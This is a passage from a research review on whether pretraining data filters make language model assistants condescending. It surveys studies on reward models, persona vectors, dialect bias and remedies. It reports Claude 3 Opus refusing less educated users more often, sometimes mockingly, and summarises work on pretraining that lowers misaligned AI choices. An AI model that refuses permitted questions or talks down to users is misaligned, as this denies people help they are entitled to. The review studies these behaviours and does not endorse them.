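The calculation assumes that the reward is independent of pretraining, but reward models are built from pretrained models. Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama showed the same difference.

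The team then trained its own reward models from Gemma and Llama on the same preference data. The gap between them narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. In a further test, that many pairs did not close the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on either Gemma or Llama.

Christian and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback deals effectively with "style, tone, and avoidance of harmful content", while differences in values persist. They measured values but not tone, so their results do not establish that post-training determines a model's manner. Llama and Gemma also differ in many ways besides their filters, so the study cannot show what in pretraining caused the difference in their values.

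In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping instruction data between models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction datasets, three times each, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

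The models' biases grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that pretraining influenced the biases more. On a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even models that shared their pretraining were only loosely alike. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which may account for some of the difference. But the pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

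Neither study changed the pretraining text while keeping everything else the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, did so using descriptions of well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Post-training reduced misalignment in the most misaligned models, but differences between the models remained. After identical post-training, and under a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with extra text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the unaltered corpus.

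The model trained with extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on the unaltered corpus, though more misaligned than the one trained with the good examples. This complicates Marks and colleagues' summary, in which bad descriptions led to worse assistants. A tendency can survive post-training, but adding more of an unwanted kind of text does not reliably make the finished model worse.

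### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for traits inside a model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal activations. A persona vector is the difference between the average activations in responses that show a trait and the average in responses that do not. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* explains how to find one:

1. Write one set of prompts that draws out the trait and another that draws out its opposite.
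2. Have the model respond to both sets.
3. Have a second model score each response for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail either test.
4. At one layer of the model, average the activations over the words of the remaining responses, separately for each set.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

If a model's activations had only two numbers per token, they might average (3, 1) for rude responses and (1, 2) for polite ones. The persona vector for rudeness would be the difference, (2, −1). Steering means adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which should make the output ruder, or subtracting it, which should make the output more polite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts steering with character training, in which developers shape a model's personality through the examples they train it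 on.

*Tracing Persona Vectors* applied the method to 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. It studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impoliteness and humour. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do.

The team could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors pointed in a rather different direction from those at the end of pretraining (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction), but they still steered the finished assistant. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The team thinks that humour requires a better grasp of how people use language in context. Irony requires a similar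 grasp, so it may develop late too, although the team did not test it.

Supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, weakened only the impolite trait, and the researchers point out that such examples are usually polite. The evil and sycophantic traits weakened only when the model learned from preferences between answers. The final stage of post-training, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, changed little more. In a second model, Apertus-8B, early vectors also steered the finished assistant, but post-training weakened the traits less overall.

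"Weakened" here means that steering had a smaller effect. It does not measure how often the assistant was rude without steering. The result for impoliteness still suggests that ordinary example answers can suppress open rudeness, while traits that can sound polite need a more specific signal. Condescension was not among the four traits, and it could behave like either kind.

The researchers say that pretraining "sets the persona" and post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. This goes too far if it means that the choice of pretraining text set the persona. Steering shows that a model can express a trait but does not explain why. All the saved versions of OLMo-3 came from one training run on one corpus, so the experiment did not compare filters. Any large sample of the web contains rude text, and the vectors appeared early, so they would plausibly form under most filters,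 whether 2% or 4% of the text was condescending. The researchers list the effect of the pretraining data as a subject for future work.

Other evidence suggests that post-training plays a larger role. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined how models represent the influence of cues such as a user's suggested answer. The direction representing this influence was faint in the base models. Alignment tuning strengthened it three- to fivefold and changed its orientation, after which it had a coherent effect on the models' answers. If condescension works the same way, post-training could turn a weak tendency that any web corpus would produce into a noticeable habit.

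### When unwanted text makes correction easier

A filter that removed all contemptuous text might make contempt harder to correct later. Li and colleagues, who added 4chan posts to C4 in different proportions, suggest that this is because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions. If a concept is rare in the training text, its direction overlaps heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing the rare concept also damages the others. They confirmed in a very small artificial model that a pattern's direction becomes more distinct as the pattern becomes more common in the data.

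They then tried several ways of correcting the models trained on real text. The table compares the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of two models' output on prompts about demographic groups. One model was trained on C4 alone, and the other on text that was 10% 4chan posts.

| Correction | C4 alone | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
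| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

After every kind of correction, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it, though the difference was small after supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this. The benefit began to shrink once 4chan text made up more than about 10% to 15% of the training data, depending on the method.

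The team kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models with 4chan posts had more training text, which may have helped them a little. The models were also small, and 4chan's abuse is much easier to recognise than polite condescension.

Still, the result weakens the assumption that a filter's effect on a base model predicts its effect on the finished assistant, because here the two effects went in opposite directions. But a developer who does not know that a model is condescending has no reason to correct it, and the uncorrected model would be like the one in the top row.

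### How finished assistants treat different users

Studies of finished assistants have found condescension directly. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 informal messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties scored on average:

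- 15% higher for condescension
- 25% higher for demeaning content
- 19% higher for stereotyping
- 9% lower for understanding the message
- 10% higher for respect

Replies to all eight varieties seemed more condescending, especially those to Jamaican and Singaporean English. Speakers of every variety except African American Language also found the replies more stereotyping. Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style did not significantly change the condescension, nor did using GPT-4 for the imitation.

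The higher score for respect seems at odds with the other scores. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters may have considered standard English respectful. A reply can evidently seem both respectful and condescending, so a developer who checked only for respect would have thought these replies an improvement.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Each group of speakers rated replies to its own variety, so some groups may have been more likely to notice condescension. The messages also came from different sources. The standard American and British ones were Reddit posts, the Jamaican ones were personal letters, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. An assistant might answer a letter more patronisingly than a post, whatever the dialect.

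In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

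The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. For highly educated users and for the other two models, the figure was below 1%. Some replies mimicked the user's supposed way of speaking, as in "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words". If the 43.7% also held for less educated non-native speakers, nearly 5% of all replies to them contained such language.

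Language models wrote most of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge may be caricatures. A model that responds in keeping with a caricature may be continuing a fiction more than judging a person. People also rarely introduce themselves with a biography, although assistants that remember earlier conversations may hold similar information about them.

All three developers trained their models on large amounts of web text, so the difference between the models suggests a cause particular to Claude 3 Opus, possibly its post-training. The evidence is weak because the developers' filters may also have differed, and because GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused so rarely that they had few chances to do so condescendingly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect both the training data and human feedback. All the assistants in these two studies are now old, so the figures may not apply to current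 ones.

### Attitudes that do not appear in the answers

An assistant can be polite to everyone and still associate some groups with bad qualities. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models, including both base and instruction-tuned ones. They took 260 statements and used versions with the same meaning in standard American English, AAL, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts presented the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured how probable each model found various adjectives as a description. For each adjective, they calculated:

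q = score after the dialect version − score after the standard American version

The score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. A positive q for "risky" means the model links the word more strongly to the dialect than to standard American English.

All ten models linked AAL and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria than Pidgin, did better than American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from national or racial identity. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them, so those results may partly reflect how that model imitates Nigerian writing.

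Abdullah and Orji built on a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues. It found that most of the models tested linked AAL to worse traits than those in any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The same models gave comparatively favourable traits when the prompt named the speaker's race. Training on human feedback widened this gap because it improved the associations the models expressed openly but left the hidden ones in place.

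This is the best evidence against the idea that post-training determines a model's attitudes. It also fits the suggestion that training a model to be courteous may reduce its contempt for outsiders less than its condescension towards the user. But the tests measure the probabilities of words, not how a model treats people, and an association with "risky" is not the same as scorn.

Some of the ten models are base models, which suggests that the association starts in pretraining, but this doesn't show that the quality filter is responsible. Prejudice against these dialects is common enough that models might learn it equally well from an unfiltered corpus. The filters appear to remove AAL documents, which could make the prejudice worse by leaving a larger share of descriptions of AAL speakers written by other people, but neither study compared models trained with different filters.

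*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned open models on 17,479 tweets in African American Language (AAL), paired with standard English versions. All six tended to prefer standard English continuations even after a passage in AAL. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for instance, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the preference most strongly. Steering the models towards AAL reduced the preference about twice as much as the best alternative method did.

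People may well feel talked down to when an assistant rewrites their words. But a preference for standard English could arise simply because standard English is far more common in the training text, without any low opinion of AAL. The study included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the preference post-training added.

### Reward models and annotators as a source

Post-training could by itself produce a preference for White Mainstream English over African American Language (AAL). In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in both dialects. They produced the AAL versions with an automatic translator. On average, the reward models agreed with the recorded preferences 4 percentage points less often on the AAL versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. All 17 gave higher scores to the White Mainstream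 English versions of the same answers. They also favoured replies in White Mainstream English when the prompt was in AAL, so an assistant trained on their scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in another dialect.

The preference for White Mainstream English was much less consistent on text written by people. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six reward models preferred White Mainstream English, nine preferred AAL and two showed no significant preference. The automatic translations may therefore have scored lower because they sounded unnatural. AAL speakers had rated text from one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness on average. The human-written test was also flawed, because the texts were not responses to prompts and the team had to leave the prompt blank.

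Mire and colleagues suggest that the people who judge answers are one possible source of the bias. Developers often hire annotators who do not represent the users, and earlier research found that people who do not speak AAL tend to perceive it as offensive. Annotators could introduce condescension in a similar way. Those who already know a subject may enjoy a knowing remark at a beginner's expense, or may not notice that an explanation is patronising because it is not addressed to them. If their choices tripled the odds of condescension, an assistant's rate would rise from 2% to 5.8% even if filtering had no effect. Users would see the same rate in an assistant whose base model was already at 5.8% and whose reward ignored tone.

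The tone of a finished assistant does not show whether its filter made it more condescending. Condescension could have come from the web pool, the example answers or the annotators instead, and if the assistant is courteous, post-training may have hidden the filter's effect. The studies of dialect speakers and less educated users show that assistants have sometimes been condescending, but they cannot show how much the filter or any other source contributed.

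Pretraining and post-training are also becoming harder to separate. Of LIMA's 1,000 post-training examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, one of the communities that pretraining filters favour, so a forum's manner can enter a model at either stage. Post-training can also influence the pretraining of later models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy* notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. A tone that annotators rewarded in one assistant can therefore be favoured in the next model's pretraining data.

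## How to test a filter for attitude and how to correct it

Researchers have tried most of the methods needed to trace an attitude from a filter to a finished assistant. The test proposed here combines them, and nobody appears to have run it. It has three steps, ordered from least to most resource-intensive. The first checks whether a filter's scores respond to tone, the second whether filtering raises the share of condescension in real text, and the third whether models trained on the filtered text treat people differently.

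### Rewriting the same documents in four tones

Researchers would take several thousand documents from the web pool and have a language model rewrite each one in four tones: respectful, neutral, condescending, and ironic at outsiders' expense. The facts and length would stay the same. Researchers would then run the filter on every version and compare the average score and the share of versions that pass the cut-off for each tone.

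The closest precedent is the Wikipedia-style rewriting test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. They compared original pages with rewrites, so any general tidying by the language model counted as an effect of the style. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that such tidying can badly distort a result. They put typos into film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. A reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and comparing the original with the rewrite would wrongly attribute that rise to the new first letter.

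Their solution is to rewrite twice and ignore the original. When GPT-4o rewrote the same review to begin with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the first letter was zero. For a document that was respectful to begin with, the calculation would be:

effect of condescension = score of the condescending rewrite − score after rewriting that version to be respectful again

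Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost the team about $60, so this step is cheap.

The method assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that they affect the score independently of tone. The first assumption could easily fail, because condescension may take extra words. The median length more than doubled in the earlier attempt to change the register of forum advice. Researchers should therefore discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than a few per cent. The second assumption is safer if researchers compare log-odds instead of probabilities, because a word-based classifier adds up its evidence in log-odds.

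People would also have to check the rewrites, without knowing which tone the model had aimed for. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of misleading cues in text classifiers, one reviewer read 100 machine-made rewrites that had already passed an automatic test. The correct label had stayed the same in 94, and the unwanted feature was gone in 98. With a sample of 100, the true rate of unchanged labels could be anywhere from about 88% to 97%. A test of tone would need several readers for each document, because people disagree about condescension more than about most labels. The literal claim in the ironic pasta answer is that the mountains are broken, so for irony "the same facts" has to mean what an informed reader would learn from the text.

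To test whether tone affects which documents pass the cut-off, researchers can count the documents for which only one version passes. Suppose that, out of 10,000 documents, only the condescending version passes in 400 cases and only the respectful version in 300. If tone made no difference, the two counts would rarely differ by more than about 50, so a gap of 100 would be good evidence that the filter favours condescension.

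### Measuring enrichment in real text

A filter could score the condescending version of a rewritten pair lower than the polite one and still increase the share of condescending text in a corpus, because real condescending pages may be longer than polite ones or cover different subjects. In the second step, researchers would draw random samples from the web pool and from the text the filter keeps, sort both by topic, register and length, and compare how common condescension is in the two samples, both within each group and overall.

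The weak point of such a test is counting the condescending passages, because detectors make many mistakes. *UMass PCL at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) reports an F1 score of 55.5% on condescension in news. F1 combines the share of condescending passages that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. Xiang and colleagues reached 52.8% in 2026. Wang and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for condescending and other passages, which gives higher figures than F1 for condescension alone. On that measure, their specialised detector, PclGPT, scored 81.1% on the news data, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4 and 52.3% for Claude 3, both now old models.

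Detector errors can also hide enrichment. Suppose the true share is 2% in the pool and 3% in the kept text, an enrichment of 1.5. The detector that Adewumi's team trained on news (47.8% detection, 3.6% false alarms) would flag 4.5% of the pool and 4.9% of the kept text, so the apparent enrichment would be only 1.1. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

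But the correction works only if the detector's error rates are the same in both samples. If the true share were 2% in both, but the false-alarm rate were 4.0% in the kept text instead of 3.6%, the corrected figures would show a false enrichment of about 1.4. Such a difference is plausible because Wang and colleagues found that detectors recognise condescension towards homeless people and poor families more easily than condescension towards migrants. A filter that changes which groups a corpus mentions therefore also changes how well the detector works.

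Irony is hard to label reliably, for people as well as models. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) reports that agreement between sarcasm annotators (kappa) was 0.56 to 0.67 in two earlier English studies and 0.81 in a third that counted only confident annotators. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o's labels reached an average F1 of 67.5% against human labels. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports that sarcasm detection also transfers poorly from countries where English is the main first language to countries where it is mostly a second language. *The Register Gap* (2026) gives a reason from Nigeria, where switching from standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm.

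People should read random samples from both the unfiltered pool and the text the filter keeps. A detector can help by flagging the documents most worth reading, as long as the readers also check a random sample of the rest.

### Training models that differ only in tone

The third step needs two corpora with the same mix of topics, registers and lengths. One is the filter's output. The other is a copy in which researchers have replaced enough condescending documents with courteous ones to bring the condescending share back to its level in the unfiltered pool. If filtering had raised that share from 2% to 3%, the two corpora would differ in only 1% of their documents.

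A difference of 1% can be enough to change a model. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text in *Alignment Pretraining*, and those about well-behaved AI reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. But they described situations much like the test questions, so scattered condescension would probably have a weaker effect. A third corpus with an exaggerated share of condescending text, perhaps 20%, would therefore be useful. If even that produced no measurable change, the test would be too insensitive to support any conclusion.

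Researchers would test each model after pretraining and after each stage of post-training. The prompts should include naive questions, which may invite condescension. They should also include questions about people outside the conversation, because post-training may be less effective at removing contempt for them than rudeness to the user.

The number of replies follows from a standard formula. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) at the 5% significance level, each arm of the experiment needs:

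n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 2% and 3%, this is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 replies per arm if the labels are perfect. Researchers who relied on the news detector's flags would need about 36,000. If successful post-training lowers the rates to 0.02% and 0.04%, telling them apart takes about 118,000 replies per arm even with perfect labels.

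### Why more replies cannot replace more training runs

Two models trained on the same corpus will differ somewhat, because training starts from random numbers and takes the documents in random order. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, therefore distinguish a single trained model from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 versions of BERT to study the difference. A claim about a filter concerns every model that developers might train on the text it selects, so it can't be tested just by collecting more replies from one model.

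Suppose models trained on the same corpus are condescending in 2% of their replies on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between training runs. Researchers who train two models on that corpus and collect 3,800 replies from each will find a statistically significant difference about 42% of the time. With 38,000 replies from each, they will find one about 78% of the time, because the extra replies measure the accidental difference between the two models more precisely.

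If there are k runs per corpus and m replies per run, the variance of the difference between the two average rates is about:

(2 / k) × [variance between runs + p(1 − p) / m]

Increasing m shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while increasing k shrinks both. In the example, about six runs per corpus with 3,800 replies each would give roughly 80% power to tell 2% from 3%. The Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method from Sellam and colleagues, handles both kinds of random variation by repeatedly resampling the runs and the test items. It also uses pairing, which suits comparisons of the same model before and after post-training.

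The real variation between runs could be larger or smaller than in the example. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. The standard deviation across models was 1.2 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.8 on another. But on stereotypes about physical appearance, the highest and lowest models were 19 points apart. An attitude measured with a small set of questions could vary as much.

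Repeating a run with only a new seed may not show how much the results vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) separated the causes and found that the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, while most came from which batch of data the researchers had drawn and from unexplained differences between runs. Researchers should therefore use a new sample of documents as well as a new seed for each run.

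These tests take a lot of computation. Each 6.9-billion-parameter run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so 12 runs would take about 240,000 hours. The error bars in that study cover variation in the prompts, not repeated training. Smaller models are more practical, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes 36 runs from scratch that compared selection methods with three seeds each. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the noise from how much a model's score moves between the last few saved versions from a single run, which takes less computation.

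Yahia and colleagues have done something close to the third step, but they measured stereotypes instead of condescension. They compared models trained on two corpora with and without further filtering by a copy of DCLM's classifier, which kept the top 10% of documents. On one benchmark, filtering raised the stereotype score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for the other. On the second benchmark, it raised the scores by 2.0 and 1.0 points. There was only one model per corpus, and if the variation between seeds was like that in the ten-model test, two models trained on the same text would typically differ by 1 to 2 points. Only the 3.7-point rise is clearly larger than that, and it is one of four comparisons. The scores changed little during post-training, which suggests that stereotypes can persist even if post-training changes a model's manners.

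### Results that would count against each view

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Filters favour privileged writers' language, and their attitudes with it | Condescending versions score no higher than respectful ones, and enrichment is 1 or less |
| Filters mainly remove noise and choose subject matter | Tone changes the score when the facts and length are fixed, and enrichment differs from 1 within matched groups |
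| Post-training decides a model's manner | Models trained on the more condescending corpus are still more condescending after the last stage |

A negative result would count against the first view only in what it claims about attitudes, since a filter could still penalise a dialect. The results could also support different views at different steps. For example, a filter might favour condescension and post-training might then remove it. The filter would then matter to developers who build on base models but hardly at all to people who use the assistant. A finding of "no difference" is informative only if the margin of error is small enough to rule out a difference worth worrying about.

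### Comparing the remedies

The right correction depends on why the filter favours condescension.

| Remedy | When it would help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A different reference set | The trusted examples are themselves condescending | Does not affect condescension that comes with a favoured subject or length |
| Matched negative examples | The classifier rewards condescending wording | Needs thousands of reliable examples |
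| Balancing by register | The filter keeps too much of a condescending register | Does not affect the choice of pages within a register |
| Labelling text instead of removing it | The model should recognise condescension without adopting it | Detector errors become false labels |
| A second filter for tone | A detector is accurate for every group | Can remove courteous text about vulnerable people |

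A developer using DCLM's recipe could select the reference set's forum answers for courtesy as well as votes. The filter would then stop favouring condescending phrases, but it might not penalise them, because it learns only what distinguishes the reference set from the pool.

Matched negatives are more precise. In the earlier invented example, "as anyone can see" appeared in 6% of the reference texts and 2% of the negative examples. Replacing about 4% of the negatives with texts that contain the phrase would bring the second figure up to 6%, so the phrase would no longer raise a page's score. For DCLM's classifier, that is about 8,200 of the 200,000 negatives. Nait Saada and colleagues removed an unwanted preference for short documents in a similar way. For tone, the negatives could be condescending rewrites of the reference texts. The positive examples should then be rewrites too, or the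 classifier might learn to recognise the rewriting model's style instead of the condescension.

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested harder negatives for a different purpose and did not measure tone. They replaced random web pages with "fluent but low-utility text", which a first classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The average benchmark accuracy of a small French model rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, but the gain may be noise, because changing only the random sample behind a classifier could shift French accuracy by 0.8 points. With another of their classifiers, keeping 15% of pages instead of 10% raised accuracy more, from 40.6% to 42.1%. A looser cut-off also lowers the limit on how far any filter can concentrate a rare attitude. Enrichment cannot exceed 10 if a filter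 keeps 10% of the pool, or about 6.7 if it keeps 15%.

Balancing by register would work like Olmo 3's selection within topics. The filter would compare forum threads only with other forum threads. FineWeb-Edu's filter could lose much of its benchmark gain this way, because most of that gain comes from its mix of topics and formats. The loss would probably be smaller for DCLM's filter, which depends more on its choice of pages within each category.

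### What harm filters do to vulnerable groups

A second filter for tone is the most obvious remedy, and developers already use similar filters for toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and lists of banned websites. They found that recent reports tend to describe these strategies vaguely, and that interest has moved to post-training.

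The pair then ran five harm filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people in the sentences each filter would remove. In this table, "post-colonial" refers to people who have origins in formerly colonised countries or belong to minorities such as African Americans.

| Harm filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
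| C4's "bad words" list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

Women lost a larger share of their mentions than men in almost every comparison. Sexual content partly explains this, since the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor. The filters also often flagged different sentences, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of those flagged by Dolma's classifier. The study covers only mentions of people prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it does not show what happens to text about ordinary people or text written by members of these groups.

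A condescension filter could do more damage to text about vulnerable groups. Every paragraph in *Don't Patronize Me!*, a likely source of training examples, was chosen for keywords linked to such groups, so a detector might learn to treat those subjects as signs of condescension. Even without that problem, if 2% of a pool were condescending, filtering with the news detector would lower the share only to 1.1% and would remove nearly four acceptable documents for each condescending one.

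### Keeping examples a model needs to recognise

Removing all condescension could also leave a model less able to notice it. An assistant may have to warn a user that a draft email sounds patronising, or explain why a joke hurt someone. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier, found that models trained without toxic text were worse at identifying toxicity. The 4chan experiments also suggest that some exposure can make an attitude easier to suppress later.

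Labelling would keep these examples. A developer could put a marker before each condescending document in pretraining, so that the model associates condescension with the marker, and then leave the marker out when the assistant talks to users. But if the detector missed half the condescension, the model would learn that condescension also occurs without the marker. Direct evidence on labelling is scarce. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention only that Llama 3's developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

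Another option is to add courteous text without removing anything. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding examples of good behaviour reduced the base model's misaligned choices much more than removing most discussion of AI, which reduced them only to 31%. The equivalent for tone would be to add documents in which experts answer naive questions respectfully. Developers could write these without a condescension detector and would lose no text about vulnerable groups.
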